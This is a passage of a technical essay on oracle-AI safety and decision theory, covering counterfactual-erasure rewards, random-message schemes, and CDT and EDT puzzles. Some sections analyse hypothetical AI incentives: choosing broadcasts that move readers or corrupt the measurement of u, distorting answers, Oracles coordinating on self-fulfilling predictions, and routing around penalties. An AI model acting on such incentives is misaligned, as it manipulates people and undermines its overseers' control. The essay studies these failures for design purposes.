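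For long messages, when Y = y, the device has now nearly always copied y. The friendly sender has a probability of only 10^−26 of existing and choosing y*, so with λ = 1/1,000 the device is 10^23 times as likely to be the source of y*, and the estimate for y* falls to 0.5. The probability that Y = y is also about λ for every string the AI might name, so likely strings lose their advantage and the designers no longer need the large powers r. The AI's best expected reward is proportional to 0.7² = 0.49 for y1 and 0.5² = 0.25 for y*, so it names y1.

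The price is that the AI can now act on the world:

- The device broadcasts strings that no person has checked. If one run in a hundred ends in erasure, this happens about once in 100,000 runs. The AI earns more when u is high, so it has a reason to pick whatever text moves its readers, or corrupts the measurement of u, most effectively. The erasure scheme existed to remove that motive.
- People who see Y learn part of M, which the original design forbids. They would also recognise an intelligible message as the AI's, because the random process almost never produces one. The figure q then describes a message that people believe an AI wrote.
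- The other estimates become unreliable. *True answers from ai* keeps its separate questions independent by assuming that M can't affect the probability of Y, and an AI that can make its own string appear violates this assumption.

A smaller λ means fewer unchecked broadcasts. If the friendly sender were the only other possible source of y*, λ could be as low as 10^−20 and copying would still be a million times as likely as the friendly sender to have produced it. But λ also has to be well above the probability that y* comes from ordinary tampering, which is 10^−15 if an intruder has a prior probability of 10^−9 and would send y* one time in a million. Nobody could train an AI on events so rare, so in practice λ would have to be large enough for real broadcasts to occur.

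Armstrong's earlier design, *Trustworthy answers via indifference*, seems at first to get the causal figure without giving the AI any real influence. It is used to test whether an event X would change the expected value of a utility function u by more than some amount c. The AI outputs a single bit, and the designers alter its utility function so that it is indifferent to every world in which the bit fails to match X or somebody reads the bit. The AI then behaves as if its output decided whether X happens. With a penalty of c for answering yes, it says yes only if E(u | X) − E(u | not X) exceeds c.

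But behaving as if one controlled X differs from intervening on X. In the worlds the AI still cares about, X happened through its usual causes and the AI's bit matches it. If X is the event that the random process produces y*, nearly all of those worlds contain the friendly sender, so the AI would say yes for any c up to almost 0.5, even though setting Y to y* changes nothing.

### Randomisation as a stand-in for intervention

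Armstrong's random process resembles the coin flip that medical researchers use to assign patients in a randomised trial. If the AI were certain that only chance determined Y, then learning that Y = y would give it no evidence about anything else, and E(u | Y = y) would equal E(u | do(Y = y)) for every string. A miraculous hypothesis is the possibility that something other than chance determined Y.

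Researchers also accept such doubts. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a nurse rigged a trial of a useless drug by giving it to the half of the patients who would recover anyway. Half of those who take the drug recover in a fair trial, and all of them do in a rigged one. Half of the patients take the drug in either case, so learning that one patient took it leaves the chance of rigging at 1 per cent. The probability that this patient recovers is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.505, which is close enough to the true figure of 0.5 for most purposes.

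The doubt becomes serious when someone looks at the whole list of assignments. With 126 patients, a fair coin produces any particular list with probability 2^−126. Suppose the list gives the drug to the 63 healthiest patients and a placebo to everyone else, and that a rigged trial would produce exactly this list one time in a million. The odds of rigging then rise from 1:99 to about 10^30:1, and researchers would throw out the trial. The AI conditions on a complete list like this whenever it gives its estimate for a 126-bit message.

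How well randomisation can replace intervention therefore depends on how many random bits one conditions on. Since a sender can't choose y with a probability above 1, it can shift the estimate by at most about ε × 2^l, where ε is the sender's prior probability and l is the number of bits. For ε = 10^−20 and 20 bits, the limit is about 10^−14. An intruder with a prior probability of 10^−9 could shift the estimate by about 0.001 at 20 bits, and by 30 bits the bound gives no protection.

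### Oracles that ignore their own consequences

Some researchers want to build causal reasoning into the Oracle itself. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes call an Oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores the effects of its prediction when choosing what to predict. They say this is equivalent to following a "lonely" causal decision theory. Because the theory is causal, the Oracle doesn't treat its answer as evidence about things the answer doesn't cause, such as what its copies will say. Because the theory is lonely, the Oracle also ignores its influence on other agents, through whom any prediction has to act.

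The worry is self-fulfilling predictions, such as the forecast of 0.9 that an AI would prefer to 0.5 if its reward counted even when no erasure occurred. A consequence-blind Oracle can't choose between such predictions, because it treats the world as fixed and so has only one answer to give. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) argues instead that people consult an oracle in order to be influenced, so it should take this influence into account and report a set of values rather than pick one self-fulfilling value.

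Causal influence diagrams show which influences each design removes. In Everitt and colleagues' diagram of an ordinary question-answering system, the answer has an arrow into the state of the world, and both have arrows into the reward. The system can therefore raise its reward by changing the world. Armstrong's erasure scheme removes the arrows into the reward when people read the answer, and the arrow from the answer to the world when they don't, so the system can't raise its reward by changing the world in either case.

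*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents the same idea with two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. Only the second copy has an arrow into the reward. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) moves the erasure entirely into the AI's planning model, so nobody has to withhold a real answer.

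None of these changes affects the arrow that causes the problem with y*. Erasure removes an arrow out of the AI's answer M, while the causal estimate requires removing the arrow from the sender into Y. An Oracle could follow CDT perfectly in choosing M, ignore every consequence of M, and still report almost 1 for y*, because it is asked about an observation.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams effectively assume an agent that follows CDT, since no information flows backwards from a decision. If an AI treated its own answer as evidence, as EDT does, the diagrams wouldn't show the resulting incentive. Rubi and Johannes think an Oracle that reasoned this way might distort one answer because doing so would be evidence that its other answers, past and future, were distorted in helpful ways.

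According to Rubi and Johannes, nobody knows how to train for consequence-blindness. In historical data, the Oracle's predictions never affected the outcomes, so an Oracle that ignores its influence and one that would exploit it get the same scores. Rubi and Johannes hope that training produces causal reasoning by default. Hiding answers doesn't guarantee consequence-blindness either. If two companies each run an Oracle that assumes nobody will see its own prediction of semiconductor prices, each Oracle will still account for the other's published prediction, and the two can settle on a self-fulfilling price that neither would have reached alone.

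LawZero's newer plan addresses the training problem by keeping the effects of published answers out of training. The predictor may still forecast what its answers will cause. Bengio and colleagues intend it to approximate the conditional probability of a statement given a context, so the probability a user gets depends on how the context is worded. A predictor that shared the example's probabilities should give u a probability of almost 1 if the context were only that Y came out as y*, but 0.5 if the context were that operators typed y* because a ranking put it first.

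## Supernatural evidence and small miracles as objections to the causal answer

CDT values a broadcast of y* at 0.5 because it leaves the sender's probability at 10^−20 even when people suppose that they send the sender's favourite message. Some philosophers object to this kind of step because they think it is perverse to ignore excellent evidence that an act and an outcome go together just because no known cause connects them. Others point out that if the past and the laws of nature settle every choice, nobody can suppose a different choice and leave everything outside their influence as it was.

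### The Principal Principle

David Lewis's version of CDT keeps an agent's own options from counting as evidence. But his Principal Principle, which he proposed in 1980, ties a rational person's credence (degree of belief) in an outcome to what that person believes about its objective chance. For example, someone who knows that a coin is fair should be 50 per cent confident of heads.

Lewis made an exception for what he called inadmissible evidence, such as a reliable seer's prediction of how a chance process will turn out. Suppose someone knows that a fair coin will land heads in 99 of its next 100 tosses. Lewis thought it would be an obvious blunder for them to remain 50 per cent confident of heads.

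The AI in the worked example doesn't need this exception, because it isn't quite certain that chance alone determines Y. The outcome y* would therefore be evidence about how the process had worked, which the AI could interpret without a seer.

### Price's coin

Price's *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011) describes a game in which Lewis's exception seems to conflict with Lewis's CDT. God offers an agent a free bet on a fair coin. A correct bet on heads pays $100, and a correct bet on tails pays $50. Satan, who has a crystal ball and is telling the truth, confirms that the coin is fair but says that it lands tails about 99 per cent of the time when the agent bets, and about half the time otherwise.

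| | Heads | Tails | Expected value, using the chances | Expected value, using Satan's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | $100 | $0 | $50 | $1 |
| Bet on tails | $0 | $50 | $25 | $49.50 |

If the agent has to bet, Satan's report makes her 99 per cent confident of tails. Lewis's exception allows this confidence, and CDT can use it, so she bets on tails. But suppose she may also decline. Satan's report now concerns only what happens if she bets, and under CDT she can't use what her own options would reveal. Price argues that this leaves her only 50 per cent confident of tails, so that CDT recommends heads.

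Lewis then has three possible answers. If he recommends heads in both games, he ignores inadmissible evidence. If he recommends tails in both, he abandons CDT in the second. If he recommends tails in the first and heads in the second, the worthless extra option of turning down free money reverses his ranking of the two bets. Lewis himself set aside agents who think they have foreknowledge of chance events, which Price considers a retreat. Lewis called such cases "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems".

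Price also uses the coin to construct a version of Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box will contain $1,000,000 if a fair coin lands tails at midnight and nothing if it lands heads. Satan reports that the coin lands tails for 99 per cent of the people who take only the opaque box and heads for 99 per cent of those who take both.

Price thinks Lewis let evidence overrule beliefs about chance but not beliefs about causes. Lewis held that nothing deserves the name "chance" unless knowing about it could constrain a rational person's credence. Price wants a similar condition for causation, that knowing about it could constrain rational deliberation. He imagines someone who keeps betting on heads, stays poor, and insists that Satan's game rewards only the irrational. He thinks people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem are in the same position.

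Price's remedy adapts a proposal by the philosopher Ned Hall, who treats chance as an expert on how to weigh evidence. For Hall, no evidence is inadmissible, because the chance of tails already reflects Satan's report. Price similarly holds that an outcome causally depends on an act if an expert deliberating about whether to perform the act would treat it as evidence about the outcome. EDT and CDT then always agree, and taking one box counts as a cause of the million being there. Price also lets people keep the ordinary notion of causation, as long as they admit that CDT has exceptions. He says that taking one box is the rational choice under either option.

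This definition would be absurd if it implied that refusing a cigarette could rid someone of a gene. Price replies that a deliberating agent can't treat her own choice as evidence in that way, because she could always act to falsify a prediction of it. He also offers a test that both camps can accept, which is to have a random device assign people to the options and see whether those assigned to one do better. People assigned not to smoke would have the gene as often as anyone else. But if a seer could foresee even random choices, people assigned to take one box would end up richer.

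By this test, y* is in the same category as the cigarettes. If operators toss a coin to choose between broadcasting y* and y1, friendly senders will be no more common when the coin selects y*. Someone who accepts Price's theory should therefore leave the probability of a friendly sender at 10^−20 and prefer y1, as a follower of CDT does.

The theories recommend different acts only if people also have supernatural evidence. Suppose a reliable oracle reports that a friendly sender exists in 99 per cent of the cases where people deliberately broadcast y*, even if they choose by tossing a coin, and in almost none where they broadcast y1. On Price's theory, y* then has a value of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995 and y1 a value of about 0.7, so the theory recommends y*.

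### Gallow's sticker

Gallow argues in *Decision and foreknowledge* that such reports create no new problem for CDT. He uses "foreknowledge" to mean knowledge caused by the future events it is about, as when an oracle perceives what is going to happen.

His main example is set on Christmas Eve. Santa has given you and your sister one present each. One contains this year's most popular toy, and the other contains coal. You have a sticker to put on either present, and it makes no difference to who opens which. An oracle tells you that the present with the sticker contains the toy. Putting the sticker on your own present is tempting, and the philosopher John Roberts, who devised cases of this kind, thinks you should. He concludes that doing so would cause Santa to have given you the toy.

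Gallow holds that you have no reason to prefer either present, because Santa has already packed them. He recommends imagining someone who can see inside. Suppose your sister values the toy at $100 and has to pay $90 to put the sticker on her present. If you see the toy in it, you know she would get the toy without paying. If you see coal, you know the sticker won't change it. Paying looks wasteful in both cases, even though it would give her excellent evidence that she has the toy.

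Hitchcock's interventionist decision theory gives a different answer from CDT because it takes two steps in the opposite order. Suppose that without the oracle, you would think your present equally likely to contain the toy or coal. In Hitchcock's theory, you first suppose that the sticker is on your present and then take account of the oracle's report, which makes you certain of the toy. In CDT, you first take account of the report, which leaves two possibilities: the toy and the sticker are both yours, or both are your sister's. You then suppose that you put the sticker on your own present. This doesn't move the toy, so your chance of having it remains 50 per cent.

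Broadcasting y* after the oracle's report about senders is like placing the sticker. CDT still prefers y1, by 0.2 times the probability that there is no sender. People who fully expect to broadcast y* should put that probability at about 0.01, which makes y1 better by about 0.002. CDT allows them to change their minds about whether the sender exists, but they must hold the fact of its existence or nonexistence fixed when they compare the messages.

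Gallow applies the same rule to coins. Suppose a bet on a fair coin costs $50 and pays $150 if it lands heads, and an oracle has said that it will land tails. If CDT valued the bet by the coin's chances, the bet would be worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25 whatever the oracle had said, so CDT would recommend taking it. Gallow agrees with critics that this would be terrible advice, but blames the assumption that chances always settle what an act would cause. If someone declines to bet on heads and the coin lands heads, it seems true that they would have won had they bet. The result doesn't depend on the bet, so a follower of CDT should hold the result fixed too, which makes the bet worth −$50 given the oracle's word.

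This answers most of Price's argument about the first coin. Even when the agent may decline to bet, she has an overall credence in heads, between 1 and 50 per cent depending on how likely she thinks she is to bet. Tails is the better bet if this credence is below a third, which it is if she thinks she is more than about 34 per cent likely to bet. Hardly anyone refuses free money, so CDT recommends tails in both games. In the version with boxes, CDT still recommends taking both, and the dispute is the usual one about Newcomb's problem.

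Foreknowledge is more awkward when the outcome does depend on the choice. A pauper is about to go into battle, with a 10 per cent chance of surviving without armour and a 90 per cent chance with it. Armour would cost his life savings, and he values his life ten times as much as his savings. An oracle tells him that he will survive. This doesn't show that he can do without armour, because if he buys it, it will probably be what saves him. With Gallow's figures, CDT recommends buying if the pauper thinks he is more than 20 per cent likely to buy, and not buying if he thinks it less likely. Gallow regards this dependence on self-prediction as a real defect in CDT, but it also occurs in cases without foreknowledge. Similarly, operators who learned from an oracle that u will be high couldn't infer that y1 is unnecessary, because broadcasting it might be the reason u turns out high.

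### What Lewis meant by a small miracle

These arguments rely on statements about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. In Lewis's account, such a statement is true if it holds in the nearest possible worlds where the person acts differently. Kment summarises how Lewis measured nearness in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*. Suppose the actual world is deterministic and operators broadcast y1 at noon. The past and the laws of nature together entail that they do so, so any world where they broadcast y* must differ from ours in its past or its laws. According to Lewis, the nearest such worlds have the same history as ours until noon or shortly before. Then a small violation of our laws occurs, which Lewis called a miracle, such as an extra nerve cell firing in an operator's brain. After that, everything obeys our laws again.

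The extra firing of a nerve cell has little in common with a friendly miracle. The hypothesis of a friendly sender is about the actual world, and the AI gives it a probability that evidence can raise. The extra firing happens only in a world that people imagine in order to compare their options. No agent performs it, and it provides no evidence about u, since its only role is to let the imagined operators type a different message.

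Supposing that the operators broadcast y* therefore gives no reason to imagine a friendly sender. If the actual world has no sender, neither does the nearest world where they broadcast y*, since a change in one nerve cell is enough to explain what they typed. In that world, u averages 0.5. If their choice is not determined in advance, no law of nature has to be broken in the imagined world.

Some philosophers reject Lewis's miracles and say that the nearest worlds obey our laws perfectly but differ from ours throughout their past. The verdict on y* would be the same on this view. As Kment notes, these differences could be very small, and changing a few microscopic details would not normally create a powerful benefactor.

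### Ahmed's bets on the past and the laws

Small miracles do affect CDT's advice if the agent is betting on the laws or on exactly what the past determines, as in Ahmed's bet on the past, described earlier. In Kment's version, P is the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws together determine that the agent will not raise her arm.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
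| Raise the arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Keep it down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

CDT recommends raising the arm, which is better by $9 whether P is true or false. It recommends this even to an agent who is certain of determinism and therefore certain that she will lose $1 by raising it. *Causal Decision Theory Is False* (Ahmed 2010) concludes that CDT is refuted.

In Ahmed's bet on the laws, an agent is 90 per cent confident that L, a deterministic theory, is true and states the laws of nature. She may assert L or deny it. She gets 1 for saying something true and 0 for saying something false, so asserting L seems the obvious choice.

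Suppose that she is equally likely to assert or deny L, whether or not it is true, and that if L is false, it would still be false whatever she said. If L is true and she is going to assert it, denying it would take a small miracle, so L would be false and her denial true. If L is true and she is going to deny it, asserting it would also take a small miracle, so L would be false and so would her assertion. Under CDT with Lewis's nearest worlds, asserting L is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Denying it is worth 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55, because her denial would also be true in the cases where L is false anyway. So under CDT she should deny L, even though she is 90 per cent sure that it is true.

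In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz traces the problem to what CDT holds fixed. An agent has no control over the distant past or the laws, so CDT seems to require her to hold both fixed. But under determinism they jointly determine what she does, so she can't hold both fixed and also vary her choice.

Defenders of CDT have responded in several ways. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, blame the standard account of counterfactuals, on which the laws would have been different if anyone had acted differently. They suggest allowing the nearest worlds to be impossible ones, or rewording the bets to refer rigidly to the actual laws. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, defends CDT by stressing that the laws act as predictors, so the cases resemble Newcomb's problem. Schwarz shares Ahmed's intuition about the laws but not about the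 past. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, he notes that if P is the proposition that the past causes the agent to keep her hand down, then P implies that she will keep it down, so the truth of P may not be wholly outside her control.

James Joyce holds that an agent whose action is already determined has no real choice, and that she should evaluate her options on the assumption that her action is not determined. Kment objects with a bet on determinism. One option pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing otherwise. The other loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and pays $1 if it is false. Joyce's reasoning favours the second option even for someone nearly certain of determinism.

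Ahmed's cases need a proposition that settles the agent's choice, at least in combination with things she is sure of. The ordinary sender hypothesis doesn't settle the operators' choice, because they could broadcast either message whether or not a friendly sender exists. They can therefore hold the sender's existence fixed without contradiction.

Suppose instead that people are certain that determinism is true and that a friendly power exists if and only if the laws and yesterday's state of the universe determined that they would broadcast y*. Broadcasting y* would then guarantee that u is 1, and broadcasting y1 would leave it at 0.7. Ordinary CDT still recommends y1, because y1 is the better message when the power's existence is held fixed. But this comparison includes a case that people know to be impossible, in which the power exists and they broadcast y1.

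### Kment's combination of the two theories

Kment intends his theory to handle both Ahmed's cases and Newcomb's problem. He begins with a principle he calls Fixity. If an agent is certain that something is true and that her decision doesn't causally affect it, she should stay certain of it whichever option she supposes she takes. In the bet on the past, she is certain that the past and the laws allow her to raise her arm only if P is false. CDT violates Fixity by counting cases where she raises her arm and P is true.

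Kment then has the agent evaluate each option on the assumption that the facts unaffected by her decision leave that option possible. If she is certain that those facts don't determine her choice, this assumption adds nothing and she should follow CDT. If she is certain that they do, the only option they leave possible is the one she takes. Assuming that an option is possible then amounts to assuming that she takes it, so she should follow EDT. An agent who is unsure uses a weighted average. Writing D for the hypothesis that the unaffected facts determine her choice, the value of an option A is

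U(A) = P(D | A is possible) × V_EDT(A, given D) + P(not D | A is possible) × V_CDT(A, given not D),

where V_EDT and V_CDT are the values that the two theories give to A.

This gives Ahmed's answer to the bet on the past, with $1 for keeping the arm down and −$1 for raising it. In Newcomb's problem, Kment recommends both boxes to an agent who is certain that the past and the laws leave her choice open, and one box to an agent who is certain that they don't. He therefore has to reject the principle that an option is better if it does better in every state that wouldn't change with the choice, but he argues that the bet on the past refutes this principle anyway.

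The advice can change abruptly. Suppose a predictor is right 99 per cent of the time and an agent thinks the million is as likely to be there as not. If she believes that the past gives one of her options a chance of 0.9999 but doesn't settle which she will take, one box is worth $500,000 to her and both are worth $501,000. If she becomes certain that the past settles her choice, one box is worth $990,000 and both are worth $11,000. Kment replies that this jump is to be expected if each option is evaluated on the assumption that it is possible, because a chance of 0.9999 leaves the other option possible and determinism doesn't. That explains the jump, but it is hard to see why advice about money should depend on a difference that could be too small for any experiment to detect.

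In the original problem, an operator's view of determinism makes no difference. People broadcast the AI's choice of message whether or not a sender exists, so both parts of Kment's formula give 0.5 for y* and 0.7 for y1.

It does make a difference in the case of the hidden power that steers people towards y*. EDT's values were 0.95 for y* and 0.73 for y1, and CDT's were 0.75 and 0.85. If the rates of steering are the same whether or not D is true, and D is independent of whether the power exists, the weight on EDT's value is 0.5d / (1 − 0.5d), where d is the probability people give D after broadcasts in which either message was equally likely. At d = 0.4 the weight is 0.25, so y* is worth 0.80 and y1 0.82. At d = 0.6 the weight is about 0.43, so y* is worth about 0.84 and y1 about 0.80. y* ranks above y1 once d exceeds about 0.48.

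## Ways to exclude, reduce or detect miraculous hypotheses

Armstrong's remedies do not change the decision theory and are meant to keep senders out of the AI's estimate. The odds that a sender rather than chance produced y are ε × α divided by the probability that chance produces y. Designers can lower these odds by making y more probable under chance, making a sender less likely to choose y (a smaller α), or making senders less likely to exist (a smaller ε). They can also keep senders in the estimate and measure how much they matter.

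### Shorter messages

Suppose people want to know which company in the Dow Jones Industrial Average to invest in. One of Armstrong's examples is "United Technologies", which takes 19 characters, or 133 bits, to spell out. A random process would produce it about once in 10^40 runs. With the usual ε of 10^−20 and α of 10^−6, the sender would then be about 10^14 times as probable as chance. But the index has only 30 companies, so the designers can number them and let Y be a 5-bit code. A random process would produce each code about once in 32 runs, which is far too often for the sender to matter.

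This also works against ordinary tampering. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that a trader has rigged the generator to name a company whose shares he owns, then after that company comes up, the odds that he did so are at most about 1 in 31,000.

However, somebody has to write the list, so it can't contain a good idea that nobody has had. Armstrong hopes that designers can discard much of the space even for something as large as a genome, but even a short sequence can leave too many options. Choosing freely among four letters at 20 positions takes 40 bits, and an intruder with a prior probability of 10^−9 can then be about a thousand times as probable as a particular sequence arising by chance.

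Splitting a long message into short pieces doesn't avoid the limit. If the AI estimates each character of y* conditional on all the characters before it, the sender still becomes more probable than chance at the thirteenth character. Estimating each character separately stops any sender from mattering, but it also makes any instruction ineffective, because one character of y1 is useless by itself. Armstrong and O'Rourke found a similar difficulty with short answers from an Oracle. Suppose people are confident that any 5-bit answer is safe to read, and they ask two Oracles for 5 bits each to choose among 1,024 options. Together, the answers form a 10-bit message, which may not be safe.

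A message of only one bit can also be improbable. Armstrong mentions asking whether the AI would want to start a nuclear war, where Y = 1 would start one. The keepers would naturally make Y = 1 very unlikely. If they set its probability at 10^−12, and the prior probability of an intruder who would certainly set Y to 1 is 10^−9, then Y = 1 is a thousand times as likely to be caused by the intruder as by chance.

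### Grouping messages into blocks

Armstrong suggests that the AI could divide the possible messages into blocks, each with a reasonable probability and a roughly constant expectation of u, and then report the expectation given that Y falls in a particular block. If a block has a probability of 1/1,000 when messages arise by chance, the odds that there is a sender, given that Y falls in that block, are at most about 1,000ε, however long the messages are.

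Blocks are useful when most of a message's detail is irrelevant. Suppose Y is a stretch of 63 genetic letters, which is again 126 bits, and only ten of the letters affect u. Grouping the strings by those ten letters gives about a million blocks, so the sender's odds are at most about 10^−14.

Instructions in English are harder to group. A block with probability 1/1,000 must contain 8.5 × 10^34 of the 126-bit strings, and there are far fewer ways than that to phrase the instruction in y1. The rest of the block would be noise, which would lower the average from 0.7 to almost exactly 0.5.

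The AI also can't sort the strings by its own conditional expectations alone. That would put y*, with an expectation of almost 1, in a separate block from the noise, and that block's probability would be far below the minimum, so the minimum has to take priority.

### Cancellation and scrambling

Some miraculous hypotheses cancel out on their own. An unknown physical process might force Y to begin 01000110, but another might just as well force it to begin 10111001. If these processes favour no string overall, their odds relative to chance stay at ε whichever string appears, as they do for a sender with no favourite strings.

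A conscious sender would favour some meaningful strings, which breaks the symmetry, so Armstrong doesn't rely on full cancellation. The friendly sender favours y* by a factor of 8.5 × 10^31, although 10^20 would be enough to overtake chance.

Scrambling the generator's output before anyone reads it would restore the symmetry. Armstrong proposes doing this with a function that the AI cannot undo. The simplest version uses a secret key of 126 random bits and flips each bit of the output where the key has a 1. A sender who controls the generator but doesn't know the key can't make y* more likely, because whatever it sends comes out as y* with probability 2^−126. Observing y* therefore leaves the odds that there is such a sender at ε.

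A secret key is safer here than a function that is merely hard to reverse. An AI with limited computing power may be unable to reverse such a function, but the ideal Bayesian reasoner in the derivations would reverse it and find the messages unequal again.

The scrambler fails against a sender who knows the key or acts after the scrambling. If one sender in a million could do either, the scrambler would in effect make ε a million times smaller, adding about 20 bits to the length at which a sender becomes more probable than chance. It would then protect a string of 15 characters, but y* has 18. One in a million may also be too low, since a power able to fix a guarded generator's output by unknown means might also be able to fix a key.

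### Describing the generator

The designers could instead reduce ε by giving the AI a full description of the set-up that produces Y and having it condition on that description. An exhaustive description, down to the laws of physics, would exclude most miraculous hypotheses.

To bring the sender's odds after y* down to 1 in 100, the description would have to make the sender about 10^14 times less likely, lowering ε from 10^−20 to about 10^−34. No description of a real machine is likely to do that. As Armstrong observes, the AI can give some weight to the possibility of influencing Y just by considering that a way might exist, even if it hasn't thought of one.

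He adds that virtual worlds could make the exclusion perfect. *AIs in virtual worlds discounted mixed utility reward* describes an AI that pursues its goals inside a deterministic simulated world and shuts down if it detects influence from outside. Because the programmers write the laws of such a world, they can describe those laws completely. But u would then measure how well things go in the simulation, and a broadcast to real people can depend on much that the simulation leaves out. A deterministic world also contains no true randomness, so Y would have to come from a calculation that the AI couldn't predict.

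### Comparing the most and least probable strings

None of these measures excludes every sender, so Armstrong also proposes a test for the ones that remain. The AI names the strings it considers most and least probable, and gives the probability of each. If the random process makes all strings equally likely and nothing else affects Y, the two probabilities should be equal.

The erasure scheme can supply both strings. If the designers put I(Y = y) into f and let the AI choose y as well as q, the AI's best expected reward is proportional to P(Y = y)², so it names the most probable string. If they use 1 − I(Y = y) instead, it names the least probable one. In *True answers from ai*, the AI reports both strings in the same message as its other answers.

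With one sender, the probability of a string is

P(Y = y) = (1 − ε) × 2^−l + ε × α(y),

where α(y) is the probability that the sender would choose y. The factor 1 − ε is almost exactly 1. Let α be the sender's probability for its favourite string, and suppose that it would never send the least probable one. Dividing the highest probability by the lowest gives

highest / lowest ≈ (2^−l + ε × α) / 2^−l = 1 + ε × α × 2^l.

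The last term is the odds that the sender's favourite string, once it appears, came from the sender rather than from chance. The ratio therefore differs noticeably from 1 exactly when those odds are not negligible.

It also limits the damage. After a string appears, the probability that the sender chose it is at most 1 − 1/ratio. Since u lies between 0 and 1, the sender can't move any estimate by more than that. (Senders with no favourite strings don't show up in the ratio, but they can add at most their prior probability.)

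| Length of message | Highest probability / lowest probability | Most that the sender can change an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 70 bits (10 characters) | 1.000012 | 0.000012 |
| 77 bits (11 characters) | 1.0015 | 0.0015 |
| 84 bits (12 characters) | 1.19 | 0.16 |
| 91 bits (13 characters) | 26 | 0.96 |
| 126 bits (18 characters) | 8.5 × 10^11 | almost 1 |

Armstrong suggests applying the test to longer and longer pieces of Y to find the length at which things start to go wrong. If the pieces all begin with the first bit, designers get gradual warning, because each extra bit can at most double the amount by which the ratio exceeds 1. This limit holds because a sender is at least as likely to send a message that starts with a given string as one that starts with that string plus a particular extra bit. Designers who see an excess of 0.000012 at 70 bits can be sure that it will still be below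 0.01 at 79 bits, and they could stop there.

The test also raises false alarms. If the AI gives a probability of 10^−9 to a fault that makes the generator print only zeros, the ratio passes 2 at 30 bits even if the fault has no bearing on u. Armstrong proposes going back and forth between the test and the description of the generator. For example, the designers could add a check for jammed circuits and tell the AI that the generator passed it. If this made the fault a million times less likely, the ratio would stay below 2 for about 20 more bits.

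False reassurance is more dangerous. An AI that optimised imperfectly could miss y* and report a ratio of 1, because its expected reward for naming y* as the most probable string is only 10^−52 times P(E). Users who already have a candidate message y can avoid the search by asking only for P(Y = y) and comparing it with 2^−l.

Reader hypotheses never affect the ratio, because a reader acts only after the value of Y is set. If the AI gave a probability of 0.5 to the hypothesis that a reader rewards yR, its estimate for yR would be 0.75, but every string would still have the same probability, so the ratio would be exactly 1.

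### Testing a skewed generator

The plain ratio is misleading if the generator favours some strings by design. In the two-bit example from the account of the AI's rewards, the strings had probabilities 0.6, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.15, which give a ratio of 6 even without interference. Armstrong corrects for this by dividing the AI's probability for each string by the string's intended probability, so that every quotient should be close to 1. If the AI assigns a 1 per cent probability to an intruder having forced Y to be the second string, its probability for that string is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.109. The quotient for that string is then 1.09, and the other three are 0.99.

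The designers may sometimes know which probabilities occur but not which string each one belongs to. Armstrong would then let the AI match strings to probabilities so that the two distributions are as close as possible, and report the remaining distance. He measures this distance by relative entropy, which is the average of log(P/P′) weighted by P, where P is the AI's probability for a string and P′ is the probability matched to it.

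This version is much weaker, because an average gives almost no weight to a rare string. If chance makes all 126-bit strings equally likely, a sender with a prior of 10^−20 can raise the relative entropy to at most about 1.3 × 10^−18 bits, even though the sender makes y* 850 billion times as probable as it should be. The matching could also hide an intruder who swapped the probabilities of two strings.

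### Giving miracles a prior of zero

A blunter remedy is to give miracles a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise. *JFK was not assassinated* (Armstrong, 2016) illustrates how such a prior can affect an agent, using one that is certain nobody assassinated President Kennedy.

If the agent had been in charge of security in Dallas before Kennedy was shot, it would have sent the Secret Service home. Just after the shooting, it believes that the films are fake, the witnesses are deluded and the body belongs to a twin or an actor. After enough failed searches for the conspirators, it expects the next piece of evidence to point to an assassination too, since such a thorough conspiracy will presumably have faked that as well. If it keeps investigating, it gives up on the conspiracy and concludes that Oswald missed and that the president's head exploded at the same moment from unrelated natural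 causes.

Bayes' rule explains the switch. Suppose the agent initially considers a conspiracy a billion times as likely as such a coincidence, and each search has a one-half chance of exposing a conspiracy if there is one. Each search that finds nothing then halves the odds of a conspiracy, so after 30 of them the coincidence is the more likely explanation.

By the end of the investigation, the agent's predictions are nearly the same as anyone else's. In a reply to a reader, Armstrong adds that the errors are largest after a moderate amount of investigation. The agent first believes in extremely efficient government conspiracies, then in miracles generally, and only after a massive investigation in one particular miracle that will never happen again. Designers who want an AI to disregard miracles are unlikely to want it to pass through the stage of believing in miracles generally.

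The worked example shows the same substitution. When one hypothesis is excluded, the next one takes its place unless it is also extremely improbable. Suppose the designers set the friendly sender's prior to zero but overlook a second friendly power that has a prior of 10^−29 and would also send y* one time in a million. At 126 bits, the second power is about 850 times as probable as chance, and the AI still reports 0.9994 for y*.

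Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, which Yudkowsky linked to in a comment on the Kennedy post, describes the corresponding problem with actions. In its example, programmers want an AI to make people happy and find that it plans to give them heroin. They add a penalty for heroin, and the AI plans to use cocaine instead. They prohibit every known drug, and it begins research on a new one. According to the article, this pattern is to be expected wherever the AI has too many options for anyone to list all those similar to the forbidden one. Noughts and crosses is safer because one can examine every square. The article recommends specifying what an AI may do instead of adding to a list of what it may not, and the list of 30 companies applies that advice to messages.

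The equivalent for hypotheses is to give every explanation of Y other than chance a prior of zero. The AI's estimates would then be 0.5 for y* and 0.7 for y1, as people want. But if the generator really jammed and printed zeros run after run, the AI couldn't consider a fault. It would have to accept an absurd coincidence or begin to doubt its own records, much as the other agent doubted the films.

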